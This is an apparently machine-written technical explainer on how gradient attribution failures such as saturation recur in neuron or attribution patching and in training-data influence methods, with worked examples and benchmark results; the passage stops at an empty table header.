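# How known failures of gradient attribution return in neuron attribution and training-data influence

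## One gradient formula used on inputs, components and training examples

Gradient attribution methods aim to explain an output of a neural network by scoring the parts of something the output depends on. If the output is a classifier's "cat" score for a photograph, the parts could be the photograph's pixels. Each part's score is the derivative of the output with respect to that part, usually multiplied by a change in the part. A large score should mean that the part mattered. Researchers first scored the pixels of images, and later the internal units of language models and the examples in a training set.

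Each use has its own name and literature. Input attribution, or saliency, scores pixels, words and other input features. Component attribution scores the network's neurons, layers or attention heads (the units that move information between positions in a text). Training-data attribution, or influence estimation, scores the individual examples the network learned from.

The derivative is attractive because it takes little compute. One backward pass, the same chain-rule computation that training uses, gives it for every part at once. But people usually want to know the removal effect, which is how the output would have differed without the part. An experiment can measure this effect directly for inputs, components and training examples, and the gradient score is an estimate of it.

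### Three removal experiments

For inputs, the experiment is occlusion. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the simplest version, which sets one feature $x_i$ to zero, runs the network again, and records how far the output score $S$ falls, $S(x) - S(x_{[x_i=0]})$. Zero is the baseline, the value that represents an absent feature. The result depends on how much of the input is covered and what replaces it. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares, only the larger squares brought out the main subject. Grey squares can also create visual artefacts, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes a variant that fills the covered region with plausible image content instead.

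For components, the experiment is activation patching. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains it with a pair of prompts for the language model GPT-2 Small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the correct completion is "John". The experimenter runs the clean prompt and stores all activations, the network's intermediate values. They then run the corrupted prompt, replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with its stored clean value, and let the later layers recompute. The metric is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". If a single patch moves the metric most of the way back to its clean value, that activation was sufficient to carry the information about who received the bag. The experimenter can also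 patch corrupted values into the clean run to find which activations break the behaviour, but Nanda regards sufficiency as the stronger evidence.

For training examples, the experiment is leave-one-out retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a model's predictions would change without a given training point. Leave-one-out retraining answers this by deleting the point, training the model again, and comparing the two models' loss (the measure of error that training minimises) on a chosen test example.

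All three experiments require a lot of computation, though the amounts differ greatly. Occlusion needs one run of the network per feature, which can take hours for a single image. Activation patching needs one run per component and prompt. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each of them at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Leave-one-out retraining needs a whole training run per example, and often more than one, because training involves chance. *LoRIF* (2026) reports training 2,550 models, 51 for each of 50 random seeds, to measure the effects of 50 examples on GPT-2 small with a training set of only 1,024 text sequences. For large language models, *Under the Influence* (2026) calls one retraining per training point infeasible. A general shortcut to the exact answer is also unlikely, since *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and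 Lowd, 2022) notes that determining a single example's exact effect on a multilayer network can be NP-complete in the worst case.

### The template

The cheap substitute comes from a Taylor expansion. Let $F$ be the output as a function of one part, with everything else fixed. Let $a$ be the part's actual value, $a'$ its baseline, and $\Delta = a - a'$ the change between them. Then

$$F(a) - F(a') = \nabla F(a)\cdot\Delta \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \;+\; \text{remainder}.$$

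The left side is the removal effect. The first term on the right is the gradient score: the gradient $\nabla F(a)$ times the change, summed over the entries if the part consists of several numbers. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Gradient attribution keeps only the first term. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) analyses the dropped terms for components and bounds the remainder by a multiple of the cube of the change. The estimate is therefore good when the change is small or the function is nearly linear between $a'$ and $a$.

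For $F(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.1x_1^2$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$, with zero as the baseline for both inputs, the output is 7.1. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it to 4, a removal effect of 3.1. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $3 + 0.2 = 3.2$ and the change is 1, so the gradient score is 3.2. The error of 0.1 equals the curvature term, which is half the second derivative, 0.2, times the change squared. The function is linear in $x_2$, so the gradient score of $2 \times 2 = 4$ equals the removal effect.

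In this example $x_1$ has the steeper gradient and $x_2$ the larger effect. Ancona and colleagues use this difference to distinguish local attribution, which is the derivative alone, from global attribution, which multiplies the derivative by the change in the input. They illustrate it with a forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The second investment has a much larger derivative, but if someone puts 50,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 52,500 and the second 10,000. An investor would use the derivative to decide where to put the next euro and the product to work out where the forecast capital came from.

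### The formulas in each setting

*Gradient times input* is the template with a baseline of zero. The score of feature $i$ is $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$, where the derivative is that of the output score at the actual input. Ancona and colleagues show how close this is to occlusion. The occlusion effect equals $x_i$ times the *average* derivative as the feature moves from zero to its actual value, an identity that holds exactly. Gradient times input replaces that average with the slope at one end. (Integrated gradients, a later refinement, averages slopes along a path instead.)

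*Attribution patching* is the template applied to activation patching. With $M$ for the metric and $a$ for an activation, the estimated effect of restoring the clean value is

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot \nabla_a M(a_{\text{corrupted}}).$$

The gradient now comes from the corrupted end of the interval. In the example above, if $x_1$ is an activation that is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the slope at the corrupted end is 3 and the estimate is 3.0 instead of 3.2. Computing the activations takes two forward passes, and computing the gradients takes one backward pass, for all components at once. Nanda estimates that the method reduces computation about 30,000-fold for the heads of GPT-2 XL, and recommends using it to generate hypotheses that can then be checked with activation patching.

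The estimate's accuracy depends on what one patches. Nanda found it decent for small activations such as head outputs and bad for the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its result. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that estimates on the residual stream were no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm than in the original. LayerNorm, which rescales activations, had been an obvious suspect because it is far from linear. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the network downstream responds to the patch. The curvature they measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The errors are also uneven across components, with four accounting for 80% of the total in a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching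 with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and measured effects (r = 0.089) in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. The estimate's accuracy on one architecture is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

*Influence functions* need one more step, because a training example does not appear in the trained network at all. What one can vary is its weight in the training objective. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the training examples, $\theta$ the parameters, $L(z,\theta)$ the loss on example $z$, and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimise the average loss. Following Koh and Liang, add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ on one example $z$ and minimise again. At the new minimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ the gradient of the altered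 objective is zero. Expanding that condition around $\hat\theta$, where the gradient of the old objective was zero, leaves

$$H(\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta) + \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0,$$

where $H$ is now the Hessian of the average training loss. So the parameters move by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$. Deleting the example means $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the chain rule carries the shift over to a test example:

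$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here $\hat\theta_{-z}$ denotes the parameters after retraining without $z$. A positive value means that removing the example raises the test loss, so the example was helpful. The inverse Hessian enlarges the influence of an example that pulls the parameters in a direction that the other examples hardly constrain. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the construction as a finite step along a path of reweighted training problems, replaced by two first-order approximations, one for the parameters and one for the quantity of interest. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes the influence function as the leading term in an expansion of the retraining outcome in the data weights.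 The influence function therefore fits the same template, with the example's weight as the part.

A model with one parameter illustrates the formula. Suppose $\theta = 5$ is the average of 100 training numbers, which minimises the mean loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The Hessian is 1. The example to delete is $z = 15$, with gradient $5 - 15 = -10$, and the test example is 3, with gradient $5 - 3 = 2$. The formula predicts a change in test loss of $\tfrac{1}{100}\times 2\times(-10) = -0.2$. Retraining without the outlier lowers the average to 4.899 and the test loss by 0.197, so the outlier was harmful and the estimate is off by less than 2%.

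Koh and Liang found similarly close agreement between predicted and actual changes for logistic regression on images of handwritten digits. For a convolutional network, the correlation was 0.86, but the network had only 2,616 parameters and the check covered only the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence. The derivation assumes a fully trained model at a unique minimum, a condition deep networks rarely meet.

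*TracIn* avoids the Hessian by following the training run that actually took place. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, define the ideal influence of a training example as the total fall in test loss over all the steps that used it. Summed over all examples, these influences give exactly the fall in test loss from the beginning of training to the end. A step of stochastic gradient descent on $z$ moves the parameters $\theta_t$ by $-\eta_t\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. Multiplying this change by the gradient of the test loss gives the first-order estimate. Since nobody keeps the parameters of every step, the practical version sums over $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_{t_1},\dots,\theta_{t_k}$:

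$$\text{TracIn}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{t_i}),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate in the stretch before checkpoint $i$. In the one-parameter model, one step on the outlier with a learning rate of 0.01 moves $\theta$ from 5 to 5.1 and raises the test loss by 0.205; the formula gives a score of −0.2. It coincides with the influence function because the Hessian is 1 and the learning rate happens to equal $1/n$.

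The expansion is accurate for a single step. On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.978 between estimated and actual loss changes. Sampling only some checkpoints adds error, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as the method's weak point. TracIn also divides the loss changes that occurred during training among the training examples, whereas the influence function estimates how the loss would change if an example were deleted. If the training set contains two copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing, but TracIn assigns influence to both.

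Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, derive the gradient dot product and influence functions from one expansion of the training loss. They train a finished model further with and without an example, and use the difference in output as the reference measure of that example's influence. Keeping only first-order terms of the loss gives the gradient dot product, which is TracIn with only the last checkpoint. Adding second-order terms gives influence functions. In their experiments, the dot product sometimes approximated the reference well at first but became less accurate with further training. Influence functions were more stable but never as accurate as the dot product at its best.

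### One subject or three

Separate research communities developed most of these methods. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that this separation obscures what the methods have in common. They sort methods for inputs, training data and components by technique, and find that each family uses perturbations, gradients, and linear models fitted to the results of many perturbations. Occlusion, leave-one-out retraining and activation patching, for example, are all perturbations. They expect practical gains from the comparison, since a remedy for a problem in one family "will likely also be relevant to others", and an empty cell in their table marks a method that nobody has tried.

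One such cell was the use of second derivatives for components, which Zhang and Wang (a different Zhang) have since worked on. They add the curvature term to attribution patching through a Hessian-vector product, which takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass. With a version that splits the patch into five steps, they report error reductions of up to 82% on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1. There are also hints that the objects of study are connected. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites a result on a transformer trained on two kinds of modular arithmetic, in which influence scores reflected whether examples depended on the same internal circuit.

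Zhang and colleagues also present the opposing view, that input, component and data attribution are distinct research areas with different aims and have done well by developing separately. On this view, a data-attribution method competes with other ways of selecting training data, and a component method with other ways of pruning a network, so it is more useful to compare methods within each field than across fields. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe (2024) add that research communities use the same words with different meanings, for historical and cultural reasons as much as technical ones. Zhang and colleagues regard this as compatible with their position.

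The unifiers have the better case on the gradient formulas, because the derivations above are all the same. Some of their other parallels are looser. They group integrated gradients, TracIn and path patching as methods that follow paths, but integrated gradients follows a path through input space, TracIn follows the parameters through training, and path patching follows connections in the network. They concede that this similarity is high-level and that the methods define a path differently. Methods that share a formula can also differ in accuracy, because they apply the same approximation to different functions and to changes of different sizes.

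| | Inputs | Components | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient taken with respect to | input features | activations | parameters, for both training and test loss |
| Change in the part | from baseline to actual value, often large | between two prompts, small for a head, large for the residual stream | a weight of 1/n, or one update step |
| Training involved | no | no | yes |
| Cost of the true effect | one run of the network per feature | one run per component and prompt | one training run per example, times the number of seeds |

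Training-data attribution, in the last column, involves the smallest interventions, but it isn't the most accurate of the three because its estimates also have to approximate the effect of a whole training process. A researcher can check attribution patching against the real effect of every head in a model. Retraining takes more compute, so checks against it are scarce and mostly small, and studies of training data often rely on indirect tests, such as whether the scores identify deliberately mislabelled examples.

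A failure of input attribution is *inherited* by another setting only if the same step of the formula produces it there and someone has measured it there. A failure that has been derived but not measured is still a prediction. Observing a similar symptom isn't enough either, because it may have another cause.

Several of the known failures arise in the gradient. In saturation, the function is flat, so the gradient is near zero even if removing the part would change the output a lot. Gradients can also be noisy, so that scores vary between neighbouring inputs or between training runs. The scores can depend on the layer at which the gradient is taken. A small change to the input or the model can rearrange the scores while the predictions stay the same.

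Large magnitudes cause other errors. A high-norm input or an outlier activation can score highly because the factor multiplying the gradient is large. A training example can score highly because its own loss is large, which makes its gradient large too.

Adding up separate scores can mislead because inputs and components interact, and because positive and negative contributions along different paths can cancel to almost nothing. The effect of removing a group of training examples can also differ from the sum of their individual effects. Some explanations look much the same after random numbers replace the network's learned weights, so they reveal little about what the network learned.

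## Flat gradients at inputs and inside the network

Saturation, in which a flat function hides a large effect from the gradient, can occur with a single input.

For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, setting the input to a baseline of zero lowers the output from 0.993 to 0, so the removal effect is 0.993. The derivative, $5e^{-5x}$, is 0.034 at $x = 1$, so gradient times input gives 0.034, about 3% of the true effect. Using the slope at the baseline, which is 5, overstates the effect fivefold.

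Neural networks contain many functions of this shape. The sigmoid and tanh functions, which squeeze any number into a fixed range, flatten at both ends. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, flattens when one weight comes close to 1. A unit that responds strongly to its input is often in such a flat region, so saturation tends to hide parts that matter. (Training examples that a model has learned well also have near-zero gradients, but because their loss is small.)

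### Integrated gradients

The usual remedy is to average the slope over the whole interval. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it for input features in 2017 as integrated gradients. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. In the example above, the average of $5e^{-5\alpha}$ over this interval is 0.993, which equals the removal effect.

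The scores of all features also add up to the total change in output, a property called completeness. To derive it, write $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ for the path. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and $\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x)$ on the right. If the output differs between the input and the baseline, the scores can't all be zero, whereas gradient times input can return zeros everywhere. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that such a property is a theorem about the method, so it doesn't depend on a particular dataset or architecture.

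Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions. Suppose two inputs feed the same saturating function, $F = 1 - e^{-5(x_1 + x_2)}$, and both equal 1. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5, but removing either one lowers the output by only 0.007, because the other is enough to keep the function flat. The local gradient is also nearly zero, so it is roughly right as an estimate of the effect of a single removal. Integrated gradients instead measures the effect of moving both inputs together and divides it between them. This matches the effects of single removals when the inputs do not interact.

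The division also depends on the path. If $x_1$ rises to 1 first and $x_2$ follows, $x_1$ gets 0.993 and $x_2$ gets 0.007. If $x_2$ rises first, the scores are swapped. Both of these paths and the straight line satisfy completeness. The straight line treats the two inputs alike, but it passes through blends of input and baseline that may never have appeared in training. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives, including paths that adapt to the model, paths through progressively sharper versions of an image, and paths defined by a generative model.

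The baseline matters just as much. Changing it from 0 to 0.5 in the one-input example lowers the score from 0.993 to 0.075, because most of the rise in the output happens below 0.5. A feature that equals its baseline always scores zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels get no credit, even if the classifier relies on them. Common baselines are a vector of zeros, the average input, samples from the training data, or a blurred copy of the input image. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method of this kind makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the baseline and path along with the scores.

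In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ points. In the one-input example, five evenly spaced points from $\alpha = 0.2$ to $\alpha = 1$ give 0.578, and fifty give 0.944. Half of the function's rise lies in the first seventh of the path, before the first of the five points. Using more points fixes this, but the computation grows in proportion.

### Saturation tests on hand-built networks

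Nobody knows for certain which inputs to a trained network should score highly. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this difficulty by setting the weights by hand. The networks were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a string one symbol at a time and update a memory. One of them detects whether a string contains *ab*, *bc*, *cd* or *dc*, possibly with other letters between the two letters. It keeps counters in its memory and changes them in steps of $v = \tanh(u)$, where the designer chooses $u$. A larger $u$ pushes the tanh further into its flat part but hardly changes the step, which can't exceed 1. Hao could therefore increase saturation without changing the network's classifications.

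Hao raised $u$ from 0.6 to 64 on the string *accb*, where *a* and *b* form the decisive pair. At $u = 8$, where the slope of tanh is about 0.0000005, gradient times input produced an all-zero map. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at $u = 64$.

But the integrated-gradients maps look different for the networks with $u$ at 8, 16 and 64, even though these networks classify every string alike and their counter steps differ by less than 0.001. Hao takes this as a failure, in practice, of implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. In theory the principle isn't violated, because the three functions differ slightly. Numerical integration probably contributes to the differences between the maps. As $u$ grows, the rise in tanh is concentrated closer to the baseline, so a fixed set of integration points can miss it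 more easily.

Another of Hao's networks predicts the next closing bracket by simulating a stack of open brackets. It multiplies its inputs by such large constants that every gradient method, including integrated gradients, returned only zeros. Completeness means that exact integrated gradients add up to the difference between the network's scores for the string and the zero baseline, so they cannot all be zero if those scores differ. The zeros most likely appear because the sum used to approximate the integral misses the points where the score rises.

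Hao also measured how well the scores identify the symbols that matter. The test deletes the highest-scoring symbol from a string, recomputes the scores, and repeats until none of the four pairs remains. Over 100 random strings, the best possible procedure deletes 42.7% of the symbols on average. On the counting network, integrated gradients had to delete 47.5%, compared with 65.7% for gradient times input and 96.1% for random deletion. A second network solves the same task by acting as a finite-state machine, rewriting its memory at every symbol. Integrated gradients had to delete 94.9% on this network, hardly better than chance, and gradient times input gave a score only to the last symbol. Occlusion, which doesn't use gradients, had to delete 52.6%. How well integrated gradients worked thus depended on how the network computed its answer, which a user of a trained network doesn't know.

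Zero scores can also have causes other than saturation. Hao tested layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network in shares proportional to activations, on a network that compares the number of *a*'s and *b*'s in a string. The method gave zero to any prefix with equally many of each. Hao's explanation is that the network's counter is exactly zero after such a prefix. Making the gates less saturated reduced the percentage of strings with these zero scores from 99.8% to 0.2%, but this doesn't show that saturation caused them, because less saturated gates also leave the counter slightly off zero.

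In today's language models, averaging gradients, as integrated gradients does, often helps with inputs but is not a dependable fix. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, scored the words in six text datasets with seven models. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is how far the prediction falls when the highest-scoring words are removed. On this measure, integrated gradients did better than gradient times input in 26 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, worse in 13, and equally well in three. It did better on every dataset with the two Gemma-2 models; for movie reviews on the smaller one, it scored 0.60 against 0.15. With Qwen-2.5 1.5B it did worse on every dataset and scored close to zero on five of the six, where gradient times input scored between 0.27 and 0.49.

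### Saturated attention

Attention is the clearest case of saturation inside a transformer. At each position in a text, an attention head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vector of every position it can attend to. These dot products are the attention scores. Softmax turns them into attention weights, and the head outputs a weighted average of the positions' value vectors.

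Suppose a patch changes a single key and with it a single score $a$. Let $C$ be the sum of $e^{a_k}$ over all the other positions, which stays fixed. The weight on the changed key is

$$w = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + C} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - \log C)}} = \sigma(a - \log C).$$

So the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of a score difference. Suppose the patch moves this difference from 8 to −2. The weight then falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a change of about −0.88. The slope of the sigmoid at 8 is 0.000335, which multiplied by the change of −10 gives an estimate of about −0.003. A gradient from the clean prompt thus misses more than 99% of the effect. At −2 the slope is 0.105, which gives an estimate of −1.05, much closer to −0.88. As in the one-input example, the size of the error depends on which end the gradient is taken at.

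Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for this failure in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used activation patching to put one activation from another prompt into the clean run, and took the true effect to be the absolute change in the negative log probability of the correct answer. They treated each head's query, key, value and output at each position in the text as a separate component, then compared each component's true rank with its rank under attribution patching.

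In one of their prompt pairs, activations from a prompt about Beijing replace those from a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in. On the 12-billion-parameter model, attribution patching ranked many components far too low, especially queries and keys. Patching many of these changed an attention weight by a large amount. Saturation should produce this pattern, and since the measurements come from a trained model, attribution patching does have the same failure in practice.

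The fix computes the softmax exactly and applies the gradient only to what follows. For a query, let $w_{\text{patch}}$ be the attention weights after the patch and $w_{\text{clean}}$ the weights before it. The estimated effect on the metric $M$ is

$$(w_{\text{patch}} - w_{\text{clean}})\cdot\nabla_{w} M(w_{\text{clean}}).$$

In the sigmoid example, the first factor is now −0.88 instead of −0.003.

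This takes little work for queries, because one operation computes all the new attention weights from the stored clean keys and the other prompt's stored queries. For keys, a direct calculation takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the text length, because each key affects the weights of every later query. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square of the length, because changing one key alters only one score per query, and that query's other weights all change by the same factor. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

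The fix corrects only the first nonlinear step after the patch. Everything downstream is still approximated linearly, and Zhang and Wang found from curvature measurements that most of attribution patching's error comes from there. The fix should therefore be most useful for components that feed directly into a saturated softmax.

The same reasoning applies to the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which also pass their inputs through a nonlinear function. Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem when scoring single neurons by patching the value after that function. For a connection that ends in a neuron, they propose estimating the change in the neuron's input linearly and then computing the neuron's output exactly. They derive this correction but do not test it, so saturation at MLP neurons remains a prediction in their study.

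### Counting forward passes and checking for misses

Kramár and colleagues want to find the components with the largest effects. As Nanda recommended, they check the estimates with activation patching, starting with the highest. Underestimating a component's effect is therefore much worse than overestimating it. An overestimate wastes one run, but they reach an underestimated component only after checking many others. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model such as Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations, too many to check them all.

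They measure how much compute this procedure takes by counting, for each $K$, the forward passes needed to verify the $K$ components with the largest true effects, including the computation for the estimates themselves. A perfect ranking would need exactly $K$ passes.

They compared attribution patching with measuring components in random order, patching random subsets of components, and patching fixed blocks before searching those with the largest effects. Attribution patching needed the least compute of these methods, and their improved version, AtP\*, needed even less. AtP\* combines the softmax fix with a second correction that drops one layer at a time from the backward pass to expose effects that cancel. On the Barcelona prompt, the softmax fix produced most of the improvement for attention components.

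The advantage persisted with less controlled prompts. The gradient methods were only somewhat less effective on two unrelated snippets of text. On sets of 100 and 120 prompt pairs, averaging reduced the benefit of the layer-dropping step, because cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt, but the softmax fix remained useful. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the softmax fix alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons when working with a set of prompts.

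These tests evaluate how components are ranked, not whether their estimated sizes are right, and they don't count overrated components as errors. The results also depend on the direction of the patch. When Kramár and colleagues inserted clean activations into the corrupted run, as in Nanda's example, AtP\* did notably worse on the task with the names, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

Verifying the top of the list doesn't show whether components further down have large effects. To bound the effects they might have missed, Kramár and colleagues patch many random subsets of components. For each component outside the top 1,024, they estimate its effect as the difference between the average effect of the subsets that contain it and the average effect of those that don't. They then use a Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, to test whether the data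 rule out an effect at least as large as a chosen threshold. The upper bound is the smallest threshold that the data rule out for every remaining component, and they report it at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence.

In one of their examples on the 12-billion-parameter model, there was a missed component with a large effect, and the bound settled near its true effect fairly early. In another, there was no such component, and the bound kept falling as they collected more samples. The procedure assumes that the effects of patched components roughly add up. Under a simple model of pairwise interactions, the bias in a component's estimate is the sum of its interactions with the other components, multiplied by the share of components in each subset. They used shares of 1% and 3%, which keeps this bias small unless the interactions are very large.

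The diagnostic doesn't rely on gradients, so saturation can't mislead it. It gives a limit on the damage, whatever the cause of the miss.

### From neurons to the connections between them

Researchers also brought integrated gradients itself inside the network. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), defined the conductance of a hidden unit $h$ as the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it:

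$$\text{Cond}(h) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

The path still runs from a baseline input to the actual input, and the unit takes the values the network computes along the way. If all information passes through a layer, the conductances of all its units add up to the change in output, for the same reason as before.

In their work on knowledge neurons, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used a path inside the network instead. To find neurons that help a language model state a fact, they scaled a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value and integrated the gradient of the correct answer's probability. If only that neuron's activation changes, the exact integral equals the effect of setting it to zero.

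Work on circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a particular task, also needs scores for the connections. In a transformer, every component reads the residual stream, so an edge runs from every earlier component to every later one. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching scores the edge from $u$ to $v$ as

$$(z_u' - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v L(s),$$

where $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the gradient is that of the loss $L$ on the clean prompt $s$ with respect to the input of $v$. The loss is typically the task metric with its sign reversed.

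Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, noticed that this is essentially gradient times input with a baseline, applied to an edge. The input literature had already described the zero-gradient problem of that formula and proposed a solution, so they took it over. Their edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, scores the edge as

$$(z_u' - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right),$$

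where $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the token embeddings of the two prompts, the vectors that represent their words at the network's input. One can't run a model on a prompt that is 40% "keys" and 60% "key", but one can blend their embeddings. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so the method needs five backward passes where the original needs one.

The averaging also makes it possible to use a metric on which the original method fails completely. Many tasks have no natural pair of right and wrong answers to compare, so researchers often use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a patch moves the model's distribution over next words from its normal one. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal, as they are on the unpatched clean prompt. The divergence is therefore at its minimum there, and a smooth function has zero gradient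 at a minimum. Plain edge attribution patching with the gradient taken at that point gives every edge a score of zero.

Suppose there are only two possible words, and a patch lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.9 to 0.6. The divergence rises from 0 to 0.226. Its derivative with respect to the difference between the two words' raw scores is the correct word's current probability minus its clean probability, which is $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$ before the patch. The divergence curves upward on both sides of this minimum, whereas a saturated function is flat over a long stretch, but a method that uses only the slope can't distinguish the two cases. EAP-IG computes gradients at blended inputs, where the distributions differ from the clean one, so the gradient is nonzero.

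Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small with six tasks, including completing sentences with names, subject-verb agreement, and naming the country of a capital city. They built circuits of various sizes from the scored edges, then replaced the activations on every edge outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt. A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves as before. They aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. Circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from plain EAP, and more faithful on many tasks. Circuits from actual activation patching were sometimes more faithful than either.

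Earlier work had judged circuit finders by how many components their circuits shared with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. The plain method did well by that standard. The saturation errors showed up only when Hanna and colleagues ran the circuits, because a circuit can have most of the right components and still lack a connection that the behaviour depends on.

EAP-IG lacks the completeness of integrated gradients. Its formula multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, which treats the activation as changing linearly. The blended embeddings do change linearly, but the activations deeper in the network don't. Suppose a hidden unit is $h = x^2$, the output is $h^2$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Conductance gives 1, which is exactly the change in the output, while the average gradient times the total change in $h$ gives 2/3.

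A variant by Marks and colleagues, from the same period, interpolates the outputs of the components instead of the input embeddings, so its path is straight in the activations it scores. It is slower because the compute it needs grows with the depth of the model. Hanna and colleagues found its circuits about as good as those from their own method.

### Scores on a common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods on the same tasks and models. Its circuit track covers the task with the names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

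Let $m(N)$ be the difference in raw scores between the correct and the alternative answer in the full model, $m(C)$ the same difference when only circuit $C$ is intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ the difference when nothing is. The faithfulness of the circuit is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit recovers none of the behaviour and 1 if it matches the full model. To avoid picking one circuit size, the benchmark builds circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. The area under this curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio, or CPR. A higher CPR is better, and it can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can outperform the full model. A companion measure, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and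 1, so it also counts outperforming the model as an error. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding what makes a model perform well, and the distance for explaining everything the model does on a task.

Edin and colleagues report the CPR of the main methods on 11 combinations of task and model. The second-to-last column below averages their figures over the four models tested on the task with the names, and the last column averages them over the other seven combinations.

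| Method | Interpolates | Average CPR | Task with names | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
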